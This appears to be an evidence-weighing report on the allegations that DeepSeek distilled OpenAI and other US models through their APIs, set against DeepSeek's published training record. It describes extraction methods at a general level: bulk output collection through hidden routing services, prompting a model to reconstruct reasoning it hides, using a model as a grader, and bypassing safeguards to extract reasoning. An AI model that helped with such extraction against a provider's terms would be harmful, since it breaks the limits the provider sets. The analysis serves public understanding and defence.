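# The DeepSeek distillation allegations and what they show about capability leaking through model APIs

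## What is distillation, and what does a model API give its users?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released the large language model V3 in December 2024. R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem step by step before answering, followed in January 2025. US technology stocks plunged because a smaller competitor had apparently caught up at a fraction of the cost, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Within about a week of R1's release, David Sacks, President Trump's new adviser on AI and crypto, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its models with the help of OpenAI's, using a technique called distillation. He gave no details, and neither did OpenAI when a reporter asked, according to Nolan (2025), *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*.

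Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The practice is common and usually uncontroversial. It led to an accusation against DeepSeek in 2025 because the alleged teacher belonged to a competitor, OpenAI, and because DeepSeek, if the claim is right, needed only the API that OpenAI sells to its ordinary customers.

### Weights, pretraining and post-training

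A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Given some text, the software that runs the model uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without anyone tracking their use, and alter it as they like. The weights of the leading models probably take up several terabytes, according to Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and testified on distillation before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April.

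Developers produce a model's weights in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the computing power. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text (Toner speaks of multi-trillion-word collections), and after each round the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant until the second stage, post-training. One part of post-training is fine-tuning, which makes the same kind of adjustment using a small set of chosen examples, such as a question followed by a good answer. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the software makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

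Distillation from somebody else's model happens almost entirely in post-training. A teacher's answers don't help a student model much until it has learned language, facts and code, so researchers begin with a pretrained student. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a way to distill from proprietary models, does this. The students in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) learned from just 4,000 teacher answers, and training changed only a small set of added weights while the original ones stayed frozen.

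In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Even at a thousand words per answer, that comes to 16 billion words, less than one percent of a two-trillion-word pretraining collection. That much text can improve a model considerably, but it can't replace pretraining.

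### What an API customer receives

Through an application programming interface (API), a customer's software sends a request over the internet to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the answer as text. The weights never leave those servers. The provider counts the customer's use, charges for it and can cap it. Under the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, for example, customers on usage-based plans pay according to OpenAI's own count, and the company can limit messages, tokens or the rate of requests.

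OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes what the API returns to customers. Models of this type write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before their final answer, but customers can't read it. In the guide's sample record, a 75-token request produces 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 and can read about 162. Harder problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. On request, the API adds a summary of the reasoning, though for the newest models a customer may first have to verify its organization with OpenAI. The API can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which is useless as training text but lets the model continue where it left off when the customer's software sends it back with the next request.

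The sample record also has a field for probabilities, which is empty in this case. When researchers at Google introduced distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition, the student learned from all the probabilities the teacher assigned. Given a photograph of a husky, a teacher might put 70 percent on husky, 25 percent on wolf and almost nothing on truck, which teaches the student more than the label "husky" alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most providers of frontier models do not expose the scores behind these probabilities. A customer who sees only text sees the one token that the software picked at each step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that distillation then reduces mathematically to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing. The customer could recover some of the lost information by asking the same question many times and comparing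 the answers, but would pay for every repetition.

An API customer gets text, sometimes with a few token probabilities or a summary of the reasoning. The customer does not get the weights, the training data, the training code, or access to the model's internal calculations. OpenAI also offers models whose weights are public. People who run its open-weight gpt-oss on their own machines can read the raw chain of thought, which its hosted models do not provide, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

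When a model works as an agent, meaning that it runs programs, searches files or calls other software to finish a task, its actions are harder to hide than its reasoning. The customer's own system often has to carry out those steps, so the customer sees each one.

### Three uses of another model's outputs

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* states that a student model can learn from another model's answers, its reasoning, and its judgments about which answers are better and why.

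The simplest form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers. The developer writes a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, and stores each prompt with its reply. Fine-tuning the student on those pairs raises the probability it assigns to each token of the teacher's replies. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) concentrates on this version because it is the most common in practice. Developers use it because good training examples are scarce and expensive to get from human experts, while a strong model can produce millions of them. Toner describes present-day distillation mainly as a way to produce training data.

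Reasoning traces also serve as training examples, and they contain more than final answers do. If a teacher model answers a competition math problem with only "17", the student learns almost nothing about how to solve it. A trace also shows how the problem breaks into parts, which approach failed, and how the answer was checked. OpenAI says it guards its traces because they can hold information that the final answer leaves out. Developers of smaller open models routinely fine-tune them on traces from frontier models, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). If the provider hides the trace, a customer can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic says that accounts it traced to DeepSeek gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. Such a reconstruction may not match what the model did, but a plausible worked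 solution may still teach a student quite well.

In reinforcement learning, a teacher model can score the student's attempts instead of supplying text for it to imitate. A short program can score a sum with a known result, but for a legal memo or a research plan somebody has to decide which attempt is better. A strong model can do that cheaply, using a written list of criteria. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way, as a reward model. The grader's reply may be no longer than a single number. A model that learned from a teacher's grades should pick up fewer of the teacher's turns of phrase than one fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, because it learns from its own wording. That would make distillation harder to detect from the finished model's output. Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of problems, and Anthropic says some of the prompts it saw were meant to get Claude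 to write them.

A provider can withhold a model's reasoning trace and still sell its answers and judgments. Many honest customers pay for these, using the model to solve problems, mark essays, compare drafts or rank search results. To stop others from using the same outputs for distillation, a provider would have to tell customers apart by their purpose.

### Ordinary practice, forbidden use

AI companies routinely distill their own models. Large models are slow and expensive to run, so a developer trains a smaller model on a large one's outputs and sells the smaller one at a lower price. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the senators, and Anthropic says that frontier developers regularly distill their own models. Academic researchers also distill commercial models, which the companies mostly regard as legitimate as long as nobody is building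 a commercial rival. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek of running distillation campaigns to train V3 and R1, but it also calls the technique legitimate and useful in research.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Under the OpenAI agreement, the customer "owns all Output" but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The customer may still train models that mainly sort or classify data, if it keeps them private, and may fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service. A shop could therefore have an OpenAI model label customer emails and train a private sorting tool on the labels, but it could not train a chatbot on the model's answers and sell it in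 competition with ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* prohibit using the service to build any competing product, and list training competing models as an example. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that distills Claude breaks that rule as well.

The companies give two reasons for forbidding distillation. Anthropic says that a competitor can use it to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. OpenAI emphasizes the safety risk that a student may pick up the teacher's skill at, say, finding holes in software without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse to help with an attack. The safety concern is serious, but the contracts forbid distillation however careful the competitor is, and a company with a lead to protect would want the same clause even without safety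 concerns.

### Capability leakage

Both reasons assume that much of what a model can do will pass through its answers into another model. Capability leakage is the part of a model's abilities that users can transfer into a model of their own by using it. Leakage doesn't include everything a customer gets from access. If a customer has an OpenAI model write a program, the program is simply what the customer paid for. Leakage is any new ability the customer's own model gains, and it remains after the provider closes the account.

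Unlike distillation, stealing a model's weights gives the thief all of its abilities at once, without the research team, the months of work, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief can also modify the model at will. Toner told the committee that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale but lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own. The developer still has to supply a pretrained student, the computing power to train it further, and prompts good enough to draw out the skills it wants. It also has to collect all of the original model's outputs through a metered API.

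A student model can also gain abilities that the prompts didn't cover. Part of OpenAI's concern about cyberattacks is that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may gain skills that also help with attacks. A provider could therefore refuse every dangerous request and still pass on some dangerous ability.

Researchers can measure leakage by training the same student model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, and comparing the results. Only the difference is due to the teacher, because the student might have improved as much on other data of similar quality. OpenAI used a related method in an internal study of cyber skills. Every run started from the same pretrained student. The baseline was the material users normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and the model's tool use), and OpenAI tested how much more the student gained from the teacher's exact reasoning.

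Only DeepSeek could make this comparison for V3 and R1, because it requires retraining them without whatever OpenAI text was in their training data, if there was any. Everyone else has to rely on account records held by OpenAI and Microsoft, what DeepSeek has published about its training, and experiments on other models.

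## What did OpenAI and Microsoft allege, and what have they shown?

The accusation against DeepSeek contains four claims: its staff had access to OpenAI's models, they collected the models' outputs in bulk, DeepSeek trained its own models on those outputs, and the outputs made DeepSeek's models materially better or cheaper to build. Each claim presupposes the one before it, so a reader can accept the first two and still doubt the last. In much of the public argument since January 2025, people have treated evidence of access as evidence for all four.

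### The accusations, from autumn 2024 to September 2026

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might have links to DeepSeek drawing a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* made this public on January 29, 2025, citing people who spoke anonymously because the matter was confidential. They said the activity might break OpenAI's terms of service, or might mean the group had bypassed OpenAI's limits on how much data a customer could draw. Microsoft declined to comment.

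Sacks had spoken of "substantial evidence" on Fox News the day before. OpenAI was more guarded, saying it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had found evidence of distillation but, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, it provided no proof. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, which draws on both newspapers' reports, the two companies investigated the accounts and then blocked them.

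OpenAI made a more specific statement to Congress. On April 16, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which includes a paragraph from a letter OpenAI wrote to the committee. OpenAI had spoken of "indications" in January, but in the letter it stated as findings that DeepSeek employees had bypassed guardrails in its models to extract reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied US models by distillation, and the American industry leaders it met expressed "high confidence" that this had happened. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, attributes the letter to an unnamed OpenAI executive. The committee published only the one paragraph, and its footnote lists the letter as on file.

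OpenAI sent the same committee a memo on February 12, 2026, and released it publicly, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. This time the company described activity that was still going on. It said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, as The News International reported from Reuters. Bloomberg's article on the memo, which the Taipei Times (2026) carried, also mentions networks of unauthorized resellers and describes the aim as training the next generation of R1. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, responded that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models,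 "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

The US government then made the accusation itself. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies on April 23, 2026, that actors based mostly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI followed on September 8. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies and discuss DeepSeek at the greatest length, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They date DeepSeek's organized campaigns to late 2024 and say that DeepSeek used the data to train V3 and R1.

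DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund where it began, had not responded to reporters' questions when Bloomberg published its story in January 2025 or when Reuters published its own in February 2026. None of the six companies named in the September advisory responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek's statements about its training data are in its technical papers. The denials have come from the Chinese embassy in Washington. It called the White House's April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Neither denial, as reported, addresses the accounts.

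### Access

The best supported of the four claims is that DeepSeek's staff had access. OpenAI is well placed to know who uses its API, because it holds each account's registration and payment details, the network addresses that requests come from, and the requests themselves. In January 2025 it attributed the access to people who might have links to DeepSeek, and by April it attributed it to "DeepSeek employees". OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what changed or published any account records.

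The committee added that DeepSeek personnel had bought dozens of accounts under aliases and paid for them through a network of international banking channels. None of the report's 43 numbered notes supports that claim, which probably came from the same meetings with industry leaders. Because the accounts were under aliases, anyone linking them to DeepSeek would have to infer the connection from payments, addresses or usage patterns, and outsiders can't judge that inference without seeing the evidence.

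OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI. That is a good reason to want the records, but a weak reason to think the companies invented the accounts. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, Microsoft raised the alarm in the autumn, before V3 or R1 came out, which is some evidence that the suspicion did not start as an excuse for losing ground to a cheaper rival. Access by itself would be unremarkable, because DeepSeek said that R1 matched or beat leading US products on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and such a comparison normally requires running the other company's model.

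### Bulk collection

Nobody has published a figure for how much data was obtained from OpenAI in autumn 2024. Bloomberg's sources spoke of "a large amount of data" and said people were "exfiltrating" it. In computer security, that word means smuggling data out of someone else's system, but here OpenAI's own servers sent the data in answer to a customer's requests. Any wrongdoing would lie in who the customer was, how they got the account and what they wanted the answers for.

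In its February 2026 memo, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had developed code to obtain outputs "in programmatic ways" and said this was "for distillation". Every API customer obtains outputs programmatically, so the accusation depends on the purpose, and OpenAI's sentence gives no grounds for that claim.

Estimates of the scale differ enormously. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to the select committee, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute put DeepSeek's early effort at a few accounts and a few thousand samples. He was supporting the accusation, so he had no motive to understate the number, but he cites DeepSeek's R1 paper for it, not OpenAI's records. The security agencies report billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. That total covers six companies over nearly two years, and press accounts of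 the advisory give no separate figure for DeepSeek. If Mahmood's few thousand samples were 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, they would come to ten million tokens, hundreds of times less than the agencies' total.

Both could be true if a small effort in 2024 grew into a large one. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing a count. Anthropic published one for Claude in February 2026, so at least one provider thought it could release such a figure without revealing how it detects abuse.

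The blocked accounts are indirect evidence. OpenAI told Nolan that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked the accounts involved. Companies don't usually block paying customers without a reason, so the traffic presumably looked suspicious to both security teams. But SecureWorld points out that traffic from a large business customer or a firm running benchmarks can look much the same. The evidence makes bulk collection likely, but its scale could be anything from a modest data set to a major operation.

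### Use in training

OpenAI's 2025 letter matters more for this claim than anything its spokespeople told the press that January, because it describes what DeepSeek's people asked the models to do. Asking a model to filter or transform training data reveals much of the user's purpose. Grading requests are more ambiguous, because developers often have a strong model grade a weaker one's answers simply to measure progress.

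Even so, a provider can't see how an answer is used after sending it. DeepSeek may have used the answers to train V3 or R1, or in an experiment it later dropped. Nolan notes that OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek did without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

OpenAI also wrote that R1 shows reasoning structures and phrase patterns that align with the behaviour of its own models. Anyone can generate text with R1, because DeepSeek published its weights. But the obvious candidate for R1's teacher was o1, OpenAI's first step-by-step reasoning model, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from customers, so only OpenAI can compare the two. The committee's report contains no samples, no method and no comparison with the reasoning of other developers' models.

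A resemblance could also have more than one cause. People have posted a great deal of ChatGPT's writing on the web, where any developer's data collection may pick it up. The same letter says that DeepSeek probably also used leading open-source models to create synthetic data, and some of those models may themselves have learned from OpenAI's.

The number of people repeating the claim is weaker evidence than it seems. Mahmood told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated its conclusion, but both articles he cites trace back to OpenAI. One is Nolan's, which relayed Sacks's remark and noted that OpenAI declined to give details. The other is a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was investigating. The security agencies may know more from their own intelligence, but SecureWorld and the other outlets that reviewed the advisory do not report any logs, sample exchanges or account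 records in it.

The agencies' list of models can be checked against DeepSeek's release dates. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they accuse DeepSeek of distilling four versions of Claude, two of Google's Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company. SecureWorld names most of them. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so it can't have trained either one on a model that customers could not use until later.

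| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek model it could realistically have fed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3 and R1 as first released |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | R1 update of mid-2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
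| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |

At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, so at most four, all variants of GPT-4, could have supplied training data for the original V3 or R1. CyberInsider identifies two of these as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the others were GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, after R1, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied it.

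The agencies may be using "V3" and "R1" as family names, since DeepSeek issued updated models under both during 2025. The list makes sense on that reading. FDD's brief mentions developers who claimed, shortly after the updated R1 came out, that DeepSeek had drawn on Gemini, and the dates make that possible. The skills on the agencies' list, which include legal specialization and carrying out tasks as an agent, also fit the later models better, since DeepSeek had trained the original R1 chiefly for mathematics, logic and reasoning. But if the agencies mean the families, most of their evidence concerns models from the spring of 2025 onward and has little bearing on the two releases that set off the dispute. For Moonshot AI, another of the six companies, the agencies match particular teachers with particular students, such as GPT-4o with Kimi-K2, but the press accounts contain no such matching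 for DeepSeek.

None of those accounts includes o1 or any other OpenAI o-series model in DeepSeek's list, which is odd because OpenAI's 2025 complaint was about reasoning outputs. The timing would have allowed DeepSeek to use o1, since OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, around the time of Microsoft's sighting and about four months before R1. Nolan adds that o1's visible answers were laid out in steps, which might have been enough to help train a rival even with the raw reasoning hidden. So the charge that R1 learned from o1 depends on OpenAI's own claim, and the agencies' list, as reported, does not support it. The charge that V3 learned from GPT-4o fits both the list and the release dates better, as GPT-4o had been on sale for seven months when V3 appeared.

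The claim that DeepSeek used some OpenAI output in V3 or R1 is credible, mainly because of OpenAI's description of the filtering requests. The public record doesn't show which outputs DeepSeek used, how many, or in which of the two models.

### Material difference

The last claim has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's letter says that reasoning outputs "can be used" to speed up the development of reasoning models at lower cost. That describes what distillation can do in general, not how much it contributed to R1. The committee went much further, calling DeepSeek's product "an imitation AI model". Mahmood, who argues that Chinese AI development depends largely on distillation, concedes that it is hard to estimate how much the campaigns are speeding that development up.

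OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek, not an American lab, was the first company to deploy a model replicating its o-series. OpenAI meant this as a sign of copying, and it may be one, but an unusually good reinforcement-learning team could also explain it. OpenAI sold o1 to many customers, and if its answers alone had been enough, other developers with plenty of computing power could also have produced a model like R1. Some of them may have held back because the contract forbade it. Still, DeepSeek's speed is weak evidence about where its ability came from.

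The agencies instead criticized the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. They call the figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation", as quoted by SecureWorld. The figure does omit a lot. Data Center Dynamics explained in January 2025 that it covers a single training run and prices it as though DeepSeek had rented the chips, though the company had its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that same week that V3 was not as cheap as people thought.

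How much distilled data would change the $5.6 million figure depends on what "true cost" means. If it means what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the sum is probably small. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, less than two percent of the figure. If the agencies mean what OpenAI and others had spent to build the models that generated the answers, the sum would be enormous, but companies don't normally count a supplier's research budget as their own cost.

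The distillation charge does not directly contradict DeepSeek's low reported costs, though FDD's brief presents it as doing so. The $5.6 million covers computing time, which goes mostly to pretraining, not to the stage where distillation happens. DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-4o heavily and still reported an honest number for the run. Any savings would have come from not paying experts to write examples and from skipping experiments. The $5.6 million never included those costs, and nobody has published an estimate of them.

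## Does DeepSeek's own record show training on OpenAI outputs?

Apart from OpenAI's account records, the main evidence about V3 and R1 is DeepSeek's description of how it trained them. DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) along with V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) a month later. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, whose supplement describes the training data in much more detail. DeepSeek has not released the data, so outsiders can only look for gaps in the description and check whether the reported results are consistent with it.

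OpenAI's text could have entered DeepSeek's training data through the web pages used to pretrain V3, the examples used to fine-tune V3, or a few thousand examples used to start training R1. DeepSeek acknowledges OpenAI text only in the web pages, and says it got there by accident.

### The training recipe

DeepSeek pretrained a model called V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then made the V3 chat model by fine-tuning V3-Base on 1.5 million examples and applying some reinforcement learning. R1 also starts from V3-Base.

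Before R1, DeepSeek built an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3-Base without showing it any example answers. For each problem in mathematics, coding, science or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts, giving its reasoning before its answer. A program compared each answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and rewarded the attempts that passed. Attempts also earned a reward for following the required layout. No person or other model judged the reasoning.

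The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, leaving the layout reward aside. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. If all 16 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a base model that already sometimes solves hard problems.

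DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this with 32 problems in each, for more than five million attempts in total. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly rechecked its own steps and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable worked examples, which it calls "cold start" data. It then used reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek combined them with about 200,000 general examples for another round of fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning produced R1. DeepSeek also distilled its own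 R1 model into several smaller open models.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes scores for each stage, in percent:

| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| V3-Base after the starting examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
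| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after the last reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

### OpenAI text in the pretraining data

The V3 report does not identify the sources of the 14.8 trillion tokens. In it, DeepSeek says only that it increased the share of mathematics and code and added more languages. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books for V3-Base, with no synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote for training. But it adds that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have acquired knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek also says it did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated data in the "cooldown phase", presumably the last part of pretraining, when the weights are adjusted less.

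V3-Base could plausibly have learned from OpenAI outputs on the web, because ChatGPT's answers had been spreading there for more than a year by 2024. If one token in a thousand of its training data came from an OpenAI model, the model would have learned from nearly 15 billion such tokens. A deliberate collection of 5,000 answers at 2,000 tokens each would be about 1,500 times smaller. But a small, well-chosen set used in post-training can change a model's behaviour far more than the same amount of text scattered through pretraining.

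Contamination may also have helped R1. DeepSeek writes that the mathematics and code in its pretraining data exposed V3-Base to many reasoning traces, which let the model propose plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports a similar explanation from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. He says that if the right answer is already among a model's top 15 or so guesses, training can move it to the top. Science News adds that V3-Base may have guessed well partly because its web data included other companies' model outputs. Some of R1's skill could therefore derive from OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek never queried them, though nobody has estimated how much. OpenAI, however, accuses DeepSeek of deliberately collecting outputs through OpenAI's API.

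DeepSeek claims to have used "exclusively" web pages and e-books, but the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes the company as saying that it also licenses proprietary datasets from outside providers. DeepSeek may have used those datasets for other models or for later stages of training. However, a data vendor can sell text that a chatbot wrote, and the buyer may not know it.

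### V3's fine-tuning examples

DeepSeek's published record is least detailed on V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek says its older model V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. For mathematics, coding and logic, it used an internal version of R1, and paired each problem once with that model's response and once with an "original response". The V3 report does not explain where the original responses came from. They could be textbook solutions, answers posted online, or another model's output.

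The internal R1 model that wrote examples for V3 raises a similar question. It must have been an earlier version of R1, because V3 came out first. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* says that DeepSeek released a preview called R1-lite, built on a different base model, in November 2024, but the V3 report does not describe how DeepSeek trained the version that wrote V3's examples. If that version was trained on OpenAI's outputs, they would have influenced V3 indirectly. They could also have influenced R1, because its general examples include part of V3's fine-tuning set.

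DeepSeek's denials cover little of this. The remark about synthetic data concerns V3-Base, which DeepSeek had finished pretraining before it used any of these examples. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* article republished by Scientific American, reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees during the *Nature* review that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. That statement does not cover ordinary chat answers, or the other uses that OpenAI described to Congress, which were grading, filtering and transforming data.

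V3's scores suggest that OpenAI's outputs would have helped it most with following instructions and little with mathematics. V3 solved 39.2 percent of the AIME problems and GPT-4o only 9.3 percent, so V3 is unlikely to have learned its mathematics from GPT-4o's answers. DeepSeek attributes the lead to distillation from its own R1 models. The two models scored much closer on following instructions, at 86.1 percent for V3 and 84.3 percent for GPT-4o.

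The V3 report also discloses that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for evaluation. DeepSeek tested closed models through their APIs on benchmarks including MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which together have about 26,000 questions. GPT-4-Turbo graded V3's answers on two chat benchmarks, as their standard procedure requires. Some of the heavy traffic and grading requests that OpenAI saw could therefore have been ordinary testing. Benchmarking would not explain requests to filter or transform training data, if OpenAI described those requests correctly.

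DeepSeek says that V3 did the grading for R1's training. V3 compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times, and DeepSeek used 66,000 of the pairs to train the model that scored R1's helpfulness. This is in tension with OpenAI's claim that its models did grading for DeepSeek, although OpenAI did not specify which DeepSeek model the grading was for.

### R1's starting examples

In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said only that it had collected "thousands of cold-start data" and listed prompting unnamed models among the ways of producing them. It was natural to suspect o1, because a few thousand worked solutions would not cost much and o1 was the best-known model that could write them.

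The Nature supplement gives much more detail. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. DeepSeek then used their versions as examples to prompt "an LLM" to rewrite more of it in the same way, and annotators checked the results. V3 also cleaned up the formatting and translated mixed-language passages. DeepSeek names the model it used at almost all the other steps, but not the one that rewrote the reasoning. The unnamed model was probably V3, which did similar work in the next paragraph of the supplement, but the wording would also fit an OpenAI model.

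Even if an OpenAI model helped write the starting examples, it would have contributed little to R1's mathematical ability. V3-Base scored 59.0 percent on AIME after fine-tuning on those examples, below the 77.9 percent that R1-Zero reached without them. The examples mostly improved how the model followed instructions and presented its work, as the jump from 46.6 to 71.7 percent on IF-Eval indicates. Help from OpenAI's models at this stage would have saved DeepSeek's annotators some time and might have left traces in R1's style.

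In his congressional testimony, Yusuf Mahmood treats the R1 paper as an admission that DeepSeek trained on external data, and cites it for his figure of a few thousand samples. The figure matches the number of starting examples, but DeepSeek attributes those to its own model, R1-Zero, and doesn't mention accounts with any American company. The only OpenAI text it acknowledges is in the web pages. Mahmood may be right that DeepSeek collected such samples, but the paper supports neither that claim nor his estimate, which is the lowest public one for the scale of the early collection.

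### Could R1 have copied reasoning that o1 hid?

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from customers. DeepSeek's defenders infer that R1's reasoning can't be a copy, because DeepSeek had no o1 traces to copy.

That inference is too quick. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek's staff had bypassed its safeguards and extracted reasoning, so DeepSeek may have had some of the traces. Without them, a developer could still train a model on o1's visible answers or on reasoning reconstructed from those answers. It could also use o1 to check solutions or to answer problems that lack an answer. Reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's needs only a final answer to compare against. DeepSeek probably had little need for o1 to supply those answers, since it describes its 26,000 mathematics problems as exam and competition questions, which usually come with answers.

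R1-Zero is stronger evidence in DeepSeek's favor than the fact that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. If DeepSeek described its training truthfully, R1-Zero learned to write long, self-correcting reasoning without seeing anyone's worked solutions after pretraining. The web pages used in pretraining could have contained little of o1's reasoning. The next question is whether the recipe works for other people.

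### Reproductions

Several groups have tried the method, and it works. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied a similar one to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and released their code and data. Their model reached about 50 percent on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47 percent that DeepSeek had reported with the same base model. Both results are far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent, but R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, has about twenty times as many weights.

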